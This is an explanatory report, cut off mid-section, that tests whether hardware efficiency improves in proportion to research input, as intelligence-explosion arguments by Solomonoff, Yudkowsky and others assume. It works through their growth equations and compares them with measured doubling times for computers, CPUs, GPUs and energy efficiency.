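# Hardware-efficiency doubling time and research compute: testing an assumption behind intelligence-explosion forecasts

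## The claim and what is needed to judge it

Several writers on artificial intelligence have argued that once machines can design computers on their own, hardware will improve faster and faster, because each generation of computers will shorten the wait for the next. They assume that hardware improves at a rate proportional to the research effort put into it, so that doubling the effort halves the time hardware takes to become twice as good.

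In the best-known illustration, computing speed follows a familiar trend, doubling every two years while human engineers do the research. Computer programs of the same ability then take over the engineers' jobs and run on the computers they design. The first doubling still takes two years. The programs then run twice as fast and do two years of work in one, so the second doubling takes a year, the third six months and the fourth three. The intervals add up to 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + …, which approaches four years but never exceeds it. Taken literally, the argument implies infinitely many doublings within four years.

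Whether the assumption holds matters even if computers never become infinitely fast, because five doublings would take ten years at the old pace and a little under four at the new one.

### Hardware efficiency, Moore's law and research compute

Hardware efficiency here means the amount of computation that a fixed sum of money buys, and its doubling time is how long that amount takes to double. If the doubling time stays constant, efficiency grows exponentially. The growth rate, measured as the yearly increase in the natural logarithm of efficiency, equals ln 2 (about 0.69) divided by the doubling time in years. Halving the doubling time from two years to one therefore doubles the growth rate, from about 0.35 a year to 0.69.

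The trend behind the illustration is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on an integrated circuit doubles about every two years at little extra cost. Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of Intel, noted a yearly doubling in 1965 and revised his forecast to two years in 1975. The law is only a regularity in what chip makers have achieved, and they have also used it to set research targets. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the possibility that Intel adjusted the growth of its research spending to keep pace with what the industry expected. The difficulty of making progress would then have varied much more than the smooth curve suggests. Yudkowsky saw no easy way to check whether this had happened.

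Transistor counts also differ from hardware efficiency, because a chip with twice as many transistors doesn't necessarily deliver twice the computation per dollar. Yudkowsky notes that the similar trend in single-processor speed broke down in 2004, while transistor density stayed on trend. Popular versions of the argument use transistors, speed and computation per dollar interchangeably. This causes no problem over some periods, but a test needs to use one measure throughout.

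The other side of the relation is research input, the total effort that people, or machines doing the same work, put into improving hardware. Research compute is a narrower term for the computation devoted to hardware research. Engineers today use it as a tool, for instance to simulate a chip before making it, but in the illustration above the researchers themselves run on it.

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a 2008 blog post on feedback loops in technology, Yudkowsky guessed that Intel would lose little speed if it had to work on computers ten years old. A former Intel engineer disagreed in the comments. In his experience, progress was probably close to linear in computing power, and he thought that computers from ten years in the future would let Intel run through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He made an exception for the manufacturing process, where shrinking a circuit takes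 physical experiments, many of which would go no faster. These are one engineer's rough guesses, and they concern computers as tools for human engineers. A program that runs on the chip and does the engineer's thinking could gain from a faster chip in ways that an engineer at a workstation cannot.

The hardware argument is related to an older one by the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that surpasses the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". His argument is about how good the designers are, so it doesn't depend on a hardware trend or give a doubling time.

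### The argument from Solomonoff to Hutter

The claim about doubling times goes back to Ray Solomonoff's *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), which assumed that the cost of computing halves about every four years. Solomonoff argued that once the community of artificial researchers is as large as the human one, the halving time will fall to two years. He expressed this in a pair of equations, which Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, summarizes as a doubling time "inversely proportional to the size of the computer science community". In Solomonoff's account, the artificial community grows because machines become cheaper, so a constant budget adds more of them each year, and because copying what a trained machine has learned costs very little.

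Yudkowsky's argument relied on speed rather than numbers. In November 1996, on the Extropians mailing list, the economist Robin Hanson had objected that getting smarter might become harder so quickly that smarter beings would take longer over each improvement. Yudkowsky (1996) replied that computer power doubles every two years, and hence every two "subjective" years, as experienced by the researchers doing the work. It would therefore reach infinity four years after computer researchers matched human ones. He called this "recursive Moore's Law" and thought it was enough to outpace any task, however its difficulty scaled.

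Hanson (1996) answered the next day that computer power is not the same as smartness, and that the step to subjective years needed a more detailed argument. That step does need one, because the historical trend measures hardware improvement per calendar year while human engineers worked at human speed. Restating the trend per year of work assumes that the pace depended only on the work done, and not on anything else that changed over those years. Even then, doubling times shorten only if each doubling takes the same amount of work as the last. If each takes twice as much, researchers whose speed doubles every time still need two years for every doubling.

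Chalmers (2010) brought the argument into academic philosophy in *The Singularity*, where he credited it to Solomonoff, quoted Yudkowsky's version and called it the "speed explosion". He distinguished it from Good's intelligence explosion, since either could happen without the other, but thought the two would work well together. If every two subjective years of work yield a machine twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, and this can continue indefinitely, both speed and intelligence pass every finite level within four calendar years. Chalmers added that the laws of physics would eventually stop the process, but he expected the limit to be far above human capacity.

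Two years later, Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, named the assumption "Solomonoff's law" and called the argument built on it the most compelling one for a singularity. He also noted that if the argument is valid, Moore's law in a sense predicts its own breakdown, through a sudden acceleration rather than the slowdown most people expect. Only outside observers would see the acceleration, because each doubling would still take two years of subjective time for the programs doing the research. Hutter asks whether anyone inside a uniformly accelerated world could notice an explosion. In this report, doubling time always means calendar time.

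Yudkowsky, the argument's best-known author, has since backed away from its exact form. Chalmers reports in a footnote that by 2010 Yudkowsky's 1996 essay was labelled "obsolete", and on his own website Yudkowsky applies the word to everything he wrote in 2002 or earlier. A 2001 mailing-list message, *Re: What is the singularity?*, already describes the shrinking intervals as something that people had speculated about half-seriously. In 2013 Yudkowsky ran the sequence again with an 18-month doubling time, so that the intervals were 18 months, 9, 4.5 and so on, reaching infinity after 36 months. He called this a naive extrapolation that one might well reject as a quantitative estimate. He kept a weaker, qualitative prediction that research should go substantially faster if researchers could use its results to make themselves faster.

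The proportionality assumption concerns how fast hardware improves at a given level of research input, whether people or machines supply it. It does not settle when machines will be able to do the research. Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide to that date because he considered software the main bottleneck, and Yudkowsky called Moore's law "a red herring" on the same question.

### Three statements that are easy to confuse

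Much of the argument's appeal comes from treating claims of very different strength as if they were one. The weakest claim is that hardware efficiency has grown exponentially, which describes a trend without explaining its cause. Nor does exponential growth imply an explosion. Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy points out on its blog that a savings account at 1% interest also grows exponentially, without making its owner unimaginably rich.

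A stronger claim is that efficiency grows faster when research input rises. Yudkowsky defends it with a story about the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had projected Moore's law continuing unchanged past the point where a $1,000 computer has a billion times the power of a human brain. Asked why such minds would not speed up the trend, Kurzweil suggested on the spot that chip design might become harder at the same rate as the designers became more able. Yudkowsky saw no reason why the two rates should match. He asks the reader to imagine minds that think a million times faster than people, and so get through a year of thought in 31 seconds. Such minds would probably need less than 18 months to produce the next generation of chips, even if they had to wait for factories and experiments. The thought experiment is a good argument that the pace depends on the researchers, but it gives no indication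 of how strongly.

Under the proportionality assumption, the growth rate rises in exact proportion to research input. The table below compares this assumption with two alternatives, each starting from a doubling time of 24 months. The square root in the middle column is an arbitrary example of a weaker response.

| Research input (start = 1) | Doubling time if input has no effect | If the growth rate rises with the square root of input | If the growth rate rises in proportion to input |
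|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 months | 24 months | 24 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 17 months | 12 months |
| 4 | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 | 24 months | 8.5 months | 3 months |

A steady exponential trend is compatible with every column as long as research input stayed constant throughout. Distinguishing between the columns requires data from a period when research input changed.

The true relationship could depart from exact proportion in either direction. People who work on the same problem duplicate one another's efforts, and Yudkowsky suspects that in many sciences social factors reduce the average contribution about as fast as new researchers arrive. But Solomonoff wrote in an afterthought to his paper that a machine with *n* times the processing capacity should be far more than *n* times as productive, because its parts can share everything they know, while human scientists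 have to talk to one another. In the paper itself, he still made the growth rate proportional to the size of the community. Exact proportion is a convenient middle value, and nobody in this line of argument derived it from data.

This report tests only this strict version, and its failure would not rule out acceleration. In the square-root column, if each doubling of efficiency doubles the researchers' speed, as in the original illustration, successive doublings take 24 months, 17, 12, 8.5 and so on. The total converges on about 6.8 years instead of four. That calculation leaves out any rise in difficulty, which could slow the process or cancel the acceleration. Sandberg notes that in models where new technology shortens the doubling time, the exact form of the function determines whether growth runs to infinity at a definite date or only speeds up.

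### The order of the test

The work begins with an equation. In the verbal argument, the word "proportional" does not specify what the effort is proportional to or whether improvements get harder along the way. An equation makes both choices explicit and yields predictions that can turn out wrong.

Judging the claim also requires measures of efficiency and research input. Computation per dollar is the natural measure of efficiency because it determines how many machine researchers a budget can pay for, but its doubling time depends on which machines one compares and over which years. One can measure research input in people, money or computation, and the choice matters because a budget may grow much faster than the number of engineers it pays.

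With both series, one can fit the relation to the historical record. Suppose, for illustration, that the doubling time started at two years and research input then grew sixteenfold. Strict proportionality would require the doubling time to fall to about six weeks by the end of the period. A doubling time still near two years would be strong evidence against proportionality. The historical record looks much more like the second case, since research effort has grown a great deal while the doubling time has not fallen.

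The fitted relation then replaces the assumed one in the loop where better hardware supplies more research input. This shows whether progress accelerates, and the result can differ from the result of the proportionality test.

Finally, judging the claim requires checking for limits that the equation leaves out. A faster researcher may still have to wait for an experiment to finish or a factory to be built, and a relation that fitted decades of human research might fail once thinking is no longer the slowest part of the work.

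## Writing the claim as an equation and deriving what it predicts

Solomonoff's 1985 paper uses only two equations. The first describes how money buys researchers. The second, which is the proportionality assumption, describes how researchers improve hardware. Combined, the equations predict infinite progress at a definite date.

### Solomonoff's two equations

Let x be hardware efficiency and c the research input, which Solomonoff takes to be the size of the computer science community, people and machines together. Both equal 1 at time zero, when the community still consists of people. Time t runs in years. The first equation is

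dc/dt = Rx

where R is the yearly spending on artificial researchers. If R = 1, a year's spending at time-zero prices buys machines with the same research capacity as the whole human community. The equation leaves out wear and replacement, so each machine stays in the community for good, and the number of people never changes.

The second equation is

d(ln x)/dt = Ac

The left side is the growth rate of hardware efficiency, so the equation is an exact form of the proportionality assumption. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that efficiency doubles every four years when c = 1, which gives A = (ln 2)/4, or about 0.1733. The doubling time is then 4/c years. It falls to two years once the machines match the human community (c = 2), and to one year when c = 4.

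The equation rests on the assumptions that twice as many researchers always work twice as fast, since c has no exponent, and that a doubling takes the same effort on advanced hardware as on primitive hardware, since A is constant. Under these assumptions, every doubling takes four "community-years" of research, whether one community works for four years or sixteen communities work for three months. Solomonoff counted ten thousand human-level machines as one community, so on his figures each doubling takes 40,000 researcher-years. The general form of the equation relaxes both assumptions by putting an exponent on c and letting progress get harder as x rises.

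A single observation, the four-year doubling time, fixes A, and it can't show how the growth rate responds to c.

### Solving for the date of the infinity

To combine the equations, rewrite the second as dx/dt = Acx, since the growth rate of x is its rate of change divided by x. Dividing the first equation by this one gives

dc/dx = Rx/(Acx) = R/(Ac)

Efficiency has cancelled on the right, which leaves c dc = (R/A) dx. Integrating both sides from the starting point, where c and x are both 1, gives

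(c² − 1)/2 = (R/A)(x − 1)

and therefore Rx = A(c² − 1)/2 + R. But Rx is dc/dt, so

dc/dt = A(c² − 1)/2 + R

which is Solomonoff's combined equation.

The square in the equation makes c reach infinity at a finite date. A quantity that grows in proportion to itself takes the same time to double each time and is finite at every date. If it grows in proportion to its own square, each doubling takes half as long as the last, so infinitely many doublings fit into a finite time. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* (2025) defines the term for AI capability and includes a second case, in which capability approaches a finite level but its rate of change becomes infinite. Solomonoff's singularity is the simpler kind, in which c itself goes to infinity.

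The date follows from adding up the time that the community spends at each size:

T = ∫ dc / [A(c² − 1)/2 + R], from c = 1 to infinity

When R is greater than A/2 (about 0.087), the integral equals 2 arctan(k)/(Ak), where k = √(2R/A − 1). When R is less than A/2, it equals ln[(1 + m)/(1 − m)]/(Am), where m = √(1 − 2R/A).

Solomonoff reports 4.62 years for R = 1, 11.11 for R = 0.1 and 21.51 for R = 0.01. The formulas give 4.52, 11.00 and 21.38, so his dates are 0.10 to 0.13 years late, which is too little to affect the argument. He doesn't explain how he computed them, but a numerical solution in coarse steps would err in this direction, because it holds the growth rate constant within each step when it should be rising. Sandberg repeats the original figures in his survey.

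The budget has surprisingly little effect on when the infinity occurs. Cutting it a hundredfold, from R = 1 to R = 0.01, postpones the infinity by only 17 years, and any budget above zero eventually leads to it. At very small budgets, each further tenfold cut adds about 13 years, which is how long hardware takes to become ten times cheaper at the ordinary four-year doubling time. In effect, a smaller budget delays the takeoff until hardware prices have fallen enough, and the takeoff then follows the same course.

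### What happens before the infinity

Solomonoff's example uses R = 0.1. He guessed that hardware with the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 million in 1985, so ten thousand such machines would have cost $100 billion. If that cost halved every four years, it would fall to about $100 million by 2025. His example starts in that year and assumes spending of $10 million a year, which puts the infinity in about 2036. The table shows what the equations give over those eleven years.

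| Years from start | Research input (c) | Hardware efficiency (x) | Doubling time | Efficiency if c had stayed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 years | 1 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 2.5 years | 2 |
| 8 | 3.8 | 13 | 12.5 months | 4 |
| 10 | 11.6 | 116 | 4 months | 5.7 |
| 10.88 | 100 | 8,700 | 2 weeks | 6.6 |

For the first four years, the process would be hard to distinguish from the ordinary trend. Nearly all of the growth comes in the final year.

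Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that infinities in science usually show where the equations stop being valid, and he forecast more modestly that the community would grow at least a hundredfold within the eleven years. In the equations, it reaches that size about six weeks before it becomes infinite.

He thought the assumption most likely to fail was that computing costs would keep falling exponentially. They had done so only because radically new technologies kept arriving, from vacuum tubes to transistors to integrated circuits. He could foresee enough new technology for several more factors of ten, but beyond that only "a faith based on performance of the past". Even his modest forecast relies heavily on that faith. It needs hardware to become a thousand times cheaper before the clock starts and another 8,700 times cheaper afterwards, a factor of almost nine million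 since 1985. Physics may well allow this, since Hutter notes that today's computers are extremely far from its limits.

Solomonoff gave the proportionality itself less scrutiny, returning to it only in an afterthought with two corrections that he thought would partly cancel. First, he might have underestimated the cost of brain-equivalent hardware by a factor of three to ten. At a four-year halving time, this delays the start by 6 to 13 years and changes nothing else. Second, because he believed that one large mind outperforms many small ones, he thought he had probably overestimated, by at least the same factor, how large a machine would have to be to do the work of the whole community. He treated this as another adjustment to the starting point, but if his belief is right, the growth rate rises more than proportionally with computing capacity, and the second equation has the wrong form.

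Hall (2013), in *Further Reflections on the Timescale of AI*, calls Solomonoff's model arguably the first formal model of the singularity. Hall objects that if each doubling of the machine researchers costs a fixed amount, infinitely many doublings in a finite time consume infinite resources. This is a good objection to the version with discrete rounds, but it has less force against Solomonoff's equations, which fix the budget per year. Total spending up to the infinite date is about $110 million, because the amount of computation a dollar buys grows without limit.

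Özkural (2011), in *Diverse Consequences of Algorithmic Probability*, tried to tie the starting date to something more measurable by replacing computation per dollar with computation per watt and asking when computers would match the brain. He put the brain at about 5 trillion operations per second per watt, roughly 830 times his figure of about 6 billion for Nvidia's Fermi chips. If efficiency improved by 85% a year, as Nvidia projected, he expected parity by 2023 (his figures actually give 2022). If it doubled every 18 months, the historical rate that the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey had found, parity would come in 2026. Cheap brain simulations could then start the explosion, provided that somebody had worked out how to simulate a whole brain. It is unclear whether computers have reached parity. Stiefel and Coggan (2023), in *A Hard Energy Use Limit of Artificial Superintelligence*,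 still described semiconductor computing as orders of magnitude less efficient than brains, but *Enabling Physical AI through Biological Principles* (2025) argues that simply comparing a processor's hundreds of watts with the brain's tens leaves too much out. Nobody has yet worked out how to simulate a whole human brain, which Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* describes as a monumental task for the coming decades. People also disagree about whether the explosion has started by some other route. When OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, experts in the University of Sydney's *Are we in the AI 'singularity'?* (2026) disagreed. None of this tests the proportionality assumption, because Özkural's dates concern when machines could join the research, not how much faster hardware would then improve.

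### Moravec's weaker assumptions

The roboticist Hans Moravec asked how much of the argument survives if better knowledge improves computers less than one might hope. Moravec (1999), in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, lets W stand for the world's knowledge and V for computer speed, and chooses units that make all the constants equal 1. He begins with

V = exp(W)

so that each new piece of knowledge multiplies speed by the same factor. If a constant number of people add knowledge at a steady rate, then dW/dt = 1, W = t and V = exp(t), which is an ordinary Moore's law.

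If computers do all the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed, so dW/dt = V. Substituting exp(W) for V and integrating gives V = −1/t, where t is negative and counts up to zero. Speed rises slowly at first, looks roughly exponential around t = −1 and becomes infinite at t = 0. Moravec considered a mixture more realistic, with people working steadily while computers gradually overtake them. Then dW/dt = 1 + V, which gives V = 1/(exp(−t) − 1). Long before t = 0, this is almost exactly the old exponential because the computers contribute almost nothing, but it also becomes infinite at t = 0.

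Because W is the logarithm of V, the equation dW/dt = V makes the growth rate of speed proportional to speed. This is the proportionality assumption with computer speed as the research input. The feedback is stronger than in Solomonoff's model, where a fixed budget has to buy the researchers. In that model, the relation between c and x derived above makes c grow only with the square root of x for large values, so hardware has to become four times as efficient before the community doubles. Two models can therefore both assume strict proportionality to research input and still differ in how quickly better hardware leads to more research.

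Moravec thought V = exp(W) was surely too optimistic. It holds if innovations are independent, so that their gains multiply. For example, one discovery might halve the computation a task needs, another might double the computation from each circuit element, and a third might double the number of elements in a given space. But new knowledge often makes old knowledge obsolete, and searching through a larger stock of it may take more computation. So he tried weaker relations. The infinity remained for V = exp(√W) and even for V = exp(W^(1/4)), and disappeared only when he weakened the relation to V = W.

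The table gives the growth rate of computer speed that each relation implies when computers do all the research. Only the relation in the first row satisfies strict proportionality.

| How speed depends on knowledge | Growth rate of speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| V = exp(W) | V | infinite at a definite date |
| V = exp(√W) | V/(2 ln V) | infinite at a definite date |
| V = W² | 2√V | infinite at a definite date |
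| V = W | constant | ordinary exponential growth |

The acceleration stops when V = W, as the last row shows. Doubling the speed then requires doubling the world's knowledge, so each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before, which exactly cancels the gain in speed.

The gap between the last two rows surprised Moravec, who couldn't solve the cases in between. We can find the boundary by adding up the time each unit of knowledge takes, which is 1/V. If V = W, the total is roughly 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + …, which grows without limit, so knowledge is finite at every date. If V = W², the total is roughly 1 + ¼ + 1/9 + 1/16 + …, which converges, so knowledge becomes infinite at a finite date. The same happens when V is W raised to any power above 1, though a power close to 1 delays the infinity for a very long time.

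Sandberg locates the boundary more precisely. If knowledge W grows at the rate W(1 + ln W), the result is a double exponential, in which the growth rate itself grows exponentially but knowledge stays finite. If the rate is W(1 + (ln W)²), knowledge reaches infinity at a definite date. Measurements of real hardware could hardly distinguish between these formulas, because they agree closely over a modest range and differ mainly in their predictions for the remote future. Whether an equation contains an infinity is therefore a poor guide to whether its next few doublings are believable.

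Some writers have chosen growth equations that avoid infinities. In a discussion that Sandberg quotes, Kurzweil doubted that there was a theoretical reason for knowledge to grow faster than in proportion to its size. He proposed a network in which each of n users gains value in proportion to log n, so total value is proportional to n log n, which leads to double-exponential growth. He tentatively ruled out anything faster because infinite information seemed unlikely. Sandberg finds that economists also often pick growth equations that exclude an explosion. He objects that an equation needn't hold forever to be accurate now. Newton's theory of gravity also contains infinities, and physicists take them as a sign of where the theory stops applying. Sandberg thinks a growth model's plausibility depends mostly on how well it fits the past and present.

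His survey includes a model of this kind that fit for a long time. The economist Michael Kremer assumed that technology grows at a rate proportional to population, and that population rises to whatever level technology can feed. The first assumption is Solomonoff's second equation with all of humanity as the researchers, and the two assumptions together again lead to infinity at a definite date. Kremer found that over much of history the growth rate of population was roughly proportional to its size. Since about 1970, though, population has not followed the kind of curve his equations produce. A relation of this type can therefore hold for a very long time and then fail before any quantity in it becomes infinite.

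### Yudkowsky's version in subjective time

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Sustained Strong Recursion* arrives at Moravec's equation by way of time instead of knowledge. Let y be the total subjective time that researchers have spent working. Yudkowsky assumes that computer speed s depends only on y, through what he calls the research curve, and in the simplest case s = exp(y). People live at a constant speed, so for them y = t and speed follows the usual exponential. If the researchers run on the computers they design, subjective time passes at rate s, and therefore

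dy/dt = exp(y)

The solution is y = −ln(C − t), where the constant C depends on the starting point. Speed is 1/(C − t), which becomes infinite at date C.

Yudkowsky acknowledges that past data can't separate subjective time from calendar time. He prefers subjective time because the researchers' work produces the chips. The argument is strong if everything else speeds up along with the researchers. In his scenario, the entire economy, including customers and investors, runs on its own chips, and robots and sensors keep pace. Doubling the speed then produces the same history in half the time, so proportionality follows almost by definition. But if chips improved steadily only because the industry kept hiring more engineers and spending more money, the fast civilization would have to expand its workforce and budget on the same accelerated schedule.

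The post measures the strength of a feedback loop by how much faster researchers would progress if they were given chips from six doublings in the future, without any of the knowledge behind them. If the researchers themselves run on the chips, they progress 64 times faster, which is exactly what proportionality requires and far more than the post predicts for Intel's human engineers.

His version also shows what a pause in progress would do. Suppose that human engineers would have been stuck on a problem from 2020 to 2030. The research curve is then flat for ten subjective years, so computer speed stays constant and the researchers keep working at the speed they had when the pause began. At 256 times human speed, they would solve the problem in two weeks. More generally, one can replace exp(y) with any forecast of how hardware would develop under human researchers and calculate how the fast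 civilization would develop. If the forecast levels off for good, so does the civilization's speed. In the comments, Yudkowsky added that such a process could stay stuck for a billion years if its output was flat.

He meant the scenario to illustrate feedback and called it not even slightly realistic. Hanson, the economist who had challenged his 1996 argument, replied in the comments that the model was extremely stark and omitted things that even the simplest standard growth models include.

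### Why stepwise halving and the continuous equation give different dates

The familiar illustration, with a first doubling of two years, reaches its limit after 4 years. The continuous version of the same assumption is

dx/dt = ax²

where the researchers' speed is x itself. If hardware would double every two years with researchers at their starting speed, then a = (ln 2)/2, or about 0.347. The solution is x = 1/(1 − at), which becomes infinite when t = 1/a, after about 2.9 years.

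In both versions, each doubling takes half as long as the one before. In the stepwise version, the researchers work at their original speed for the full two years and then switch to computers that are twice as fast. In the continuous version, they benefit from each small improvement as soon as they make it, so the first doubling takes 1.44 years instead of 2. The following doublings take 0.72 years, 0.36 years and so on, for a total of 2.9 years. If a is chosen so that the first doubling takes two years, the continuous equation reaches its limit after exactly 4 years, like the stepwise version.

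Yudkowsky's post mixes the continuous and stepwise versions. It gives the continuous equation but then describes a first doubling of 18 months followed by one of nine, which is the stepwise sequence and reaches infinity after 36 months. With a research curve that doubles every 18 subjective months, the continuous equation gives a first doubling after 13 months and reaches infinity after 26.

The two versions differ in their generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop from better hardware to better research to the next hardware. The stepwise version allows one upgrade per doubling, and the continuous version allows upgrades without any delay. Researchers who upgraded twice per doubling would reach the limit after about 3.4 years, and those who upgraded four times would reach it after about 3.1. In all these cases the generation time shrinks along with the doubling time. If the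 generation time can't fall below some minimum, however short, hardware efficiency never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of generations fit into any period.

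## Measuring how fast hardware efficiency has doubled

Solomonoff and Yudkowsky assumed doubling times ranging from 18 months to four years. Each is close to a measured rate for some kind of machine in some period, but none fits the whole record. Testing the proportionality assumption requires measurements over several decades, and the result depends on what one measures.

### Four candidate measures

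The oldest measure is the number of transistors on a chip. *Implications of Historical Trends in the Electrical Efficiency of Computing* (Koomey, Berard and colleagues, 2011) reports that this number doubled about every 1.8 years in microprocessors from 1971 to 2006. Transistor counts capture progress in manufacturing, but they leave out the chip's price and how much work the transistors do. Leaving out the work mattered less before about 2004 because of Dennard scaling, which meant that a chip's power consumption depended on its area and not on how many transistors it held. When Dennard scaling ended, heat stopped engineers from raising clock speeds much further, and they used the extra transistors to put several processors on one chip.

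The claim depends on computation per constant dollar, the x in Solomonoff's equations. This is harder to measure, because prices vary between buyers and computers do very different work from one decade to the next. It also takes two forms: throughput, which is how many tasks a machine completes in an hour, and speed, which is how soon it finishes a single task. Solomonoff's version of the argument depends on throughput because it involves ever more researchers, while Yudkowsky's depends on speed because it involves ever faster ones.

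Computation per joule reflects the cost of electricity but not the cost of the chip. This measure would matter most if power were the scarce input.

The price-performance of AI chips is the amount of computation per dollar for one class of machine. If the machines doing the research are neural networks, this measure is the closest to the assumption being tested. But the record covers only about twenty years, and some of the gains come from specialisation that does little for other programs.

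### The cost of computation since 1945

Nordhaus (2007) compiled the longest series in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*. It starts with clerks doing sums by hand and includes data on 253 devices, from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. No single test suits all of these devices, so he linked several. He used addition time for the earliest machines, formulas (including one by Moravec) that combine arithmetic speed and memory for mid-century computers, and suites of real programs for recent ones. His costs include interest, depreciation and operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

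Errors could build up along such a chain, so Nordhaus checked the index by having a personal computer carry out 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. Measured directly, the computer was 470 billion times as fast as a person, compared with 410 billion times on the chained index. This supports the index's estimate of the total gain, but doesn't test whether the index puts the gains in the right decades.

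*Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) extended this approach to 2022, using chip prices instead of the prices of whole computers. It measured the performance of central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers, with industry-standard benchmarks. For graphics processing units (GPUs), which do many simple calculations at once and now run most AI, it used peak speed. Both studies fitted trends whose slope could change at set dates. The doubling times below follow from their fitted rates.

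| Period | Whole computers (Nordhaus) | CPUs (Coyle and Hampton) | GPUs (Coyle and Hampton) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years | | |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years | | |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years | | |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years | | |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years | | |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years | | |
| 2000–2005 | | 1.5 years | |
| 2005–2015 | | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | | 21 years | 3.7 years |

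Nordhaus's regression shows almost no trend in the cost of computing before 1945. The doubling time then lengthened for forty years before dropping to eleven months. He couldn't establish why progress slowed in the 1960s and 1970s.

The US government's official price index for computers and related equipment implies much slower progress, with a doubling time of nearly four years for 1990–2004, compared with 1.2 years in Nordhaus's data for 1990–2002. Nordhaus gives two reasons for the difference. First, official indexes track the prices of components and don't measure performance. Second, computers increasingly perform functions other than computation. In late 2005, an $809 Dell contained a $218 processor, and the rest of the price covered disks, ports, software and assembly, which probably get cheaper more slowly.

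The CPU figure of 21 years is fragile because it averages four benchmarks with different results. One shows the cost of computation rising after 2015, though all four show slower progress than in 2000–2005. Coyle and Hampton date the slowdown to the mid-2010s in their abstract, and to 2010 in the abstract of their journal version, *21st century progress in computing* (2023). But their regressions show the average rate of progress for CPUs falling by more than half after 2005, when Dennard scaling had just ended.

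Single-task speed per dollar has improved more slowly than throughput per dollar. For programs that work with whole numbers, throughput per dollar doubled every 1.2 years in 2000–2005 and every 5.9 years after 2015. The doubling time for single-task speed per dollar rose from 2.7 years to 12.5, and the last figure is statistically indistinguishable from no progress. This weakens the version of the argument in which each researcher thinks faster, though less so if the researcher is a neural network whose arithmetic can be spread over many processors.

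The estimated doubling time depends as much on the mix of chips as on the choice of benchmark. When Coyle and Hampton combined CPUs and GPUs into one index, they had no data on how much computing each type did, so they tried different assumptions. The doubling time after 2015 was about 16 years if GPUs did 5% of the computing by 2022, and 3.6 years if they did half. A large shift of work to specialised chips can therefore make hardware efficiency rise quickly even while each type of chip improves more slowly than before.

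### Koomey's law

Koomey and colleagues combined Nordhaus's performance data with measurements of the power that computers draw at full load. From 1946 to 2009, computations per kilowatt-hour doubled every 1.57 years, a trend now known as Koomey's law. For personal computers alone, the doubling time was 1.52 years from 1975 to 2009. Efficiency doubled slightly faster in the vacuum-tube era, every 1.35 years up to 1958.

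Efficiency doubled more slowly after 2000 than the long-run average implies. Koomey explains in *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time* that he had not looked at those years in detail. When he did, the same data gave a doubling time of 2.6 years, and new figures from the chip maker AMD for 2008–2016 fell almost exactly on this slower trend. Over a decade, the slower doubling reduces the efficiency gain from about 80-fold to 14-fold. It also moves the later of Özkural's two dates for matching the brain's efficiency from 2026 to about 2036.

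Most of the slowdown disappears when efficiency is measured at light loads. Koomey and AMD's Samuel Naffziger reported in Electronic Design in 2016 that the efficiency of servers at full load had doubled every 2.9 years since 2009. At the light loads typical of company data centres, it had doubled every 1.7 years, largely because engineers had cut the power that chips waste while idle. Cutting idle power saves energy in a laptop or an office server, but machine researchers would presumably work without a break, so efficiency at full load is the better guide for them.

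### Has progress in AI chips accelerated?

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in computing, has measured the price-performance of GPUs in two different ways. Its *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers 470 GPU models released between 2006 and 2021. Operations per second per dollar doubled every 2.5 years across all of them, every 2.95 years among the fastest, and every 2.07 years among those AI researchers typically used.

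The newest series, Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, gives a doubling time of 1.7 years for 2023–2025. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still listed this as the current figure in November 2026. The series covers 24 AI chips and weights each by how much buyers spent on it. It measures performance in bit-operations (the number of operations multiplied by the number of bits in each), so lower-precision operations count for less.

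Most of the fall from 2.5 years to 1.7 could come from the change of method rather than from faster progress. The older figure for AI researchers' GPUs, 2.07 years, lies within the newer estimate's 90% range of 1.4 to 2.3 years. Three years is also a short period for measuring hardware that improves in jumps. Performance per dollar grew by only 6% a year until mid-2024, a doubling time of 12 years, and then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Data from either half of the period alone would suggest a large change of pace.

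Prices add to the uncertainty. Most of these chips have no single list price, so Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid. By these estimates, performance per dollar of Nvidia's H100 rose by a quarter between early 2023 and late 2025 because the same chip's price fell, both in dollars and relative to inflation. For Google's and Amazon's own chips, the series uses the cost of procuring them, which leaves out the large profit margin that Nvidia's customers pay. If more spending moved to those chips, measured efficiency would rise even without an engineering advance.

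### The dispute over Huang's law

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in 2018 that the company's GPUs had become 25 times faster in five years, which means a doubling every 13 months. Journalists named the trend Huang's law. The Chip Letter's *There's a new law going on* quotes a later figure from Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, of a 317-fold increase between November 2012 and May 2020 for an important class of AI calculations. Dally (2024), in *DL Efficiency Through Technology*, put the gain at 5,000-fold in twelve years, or slightly more than one doubling a year.

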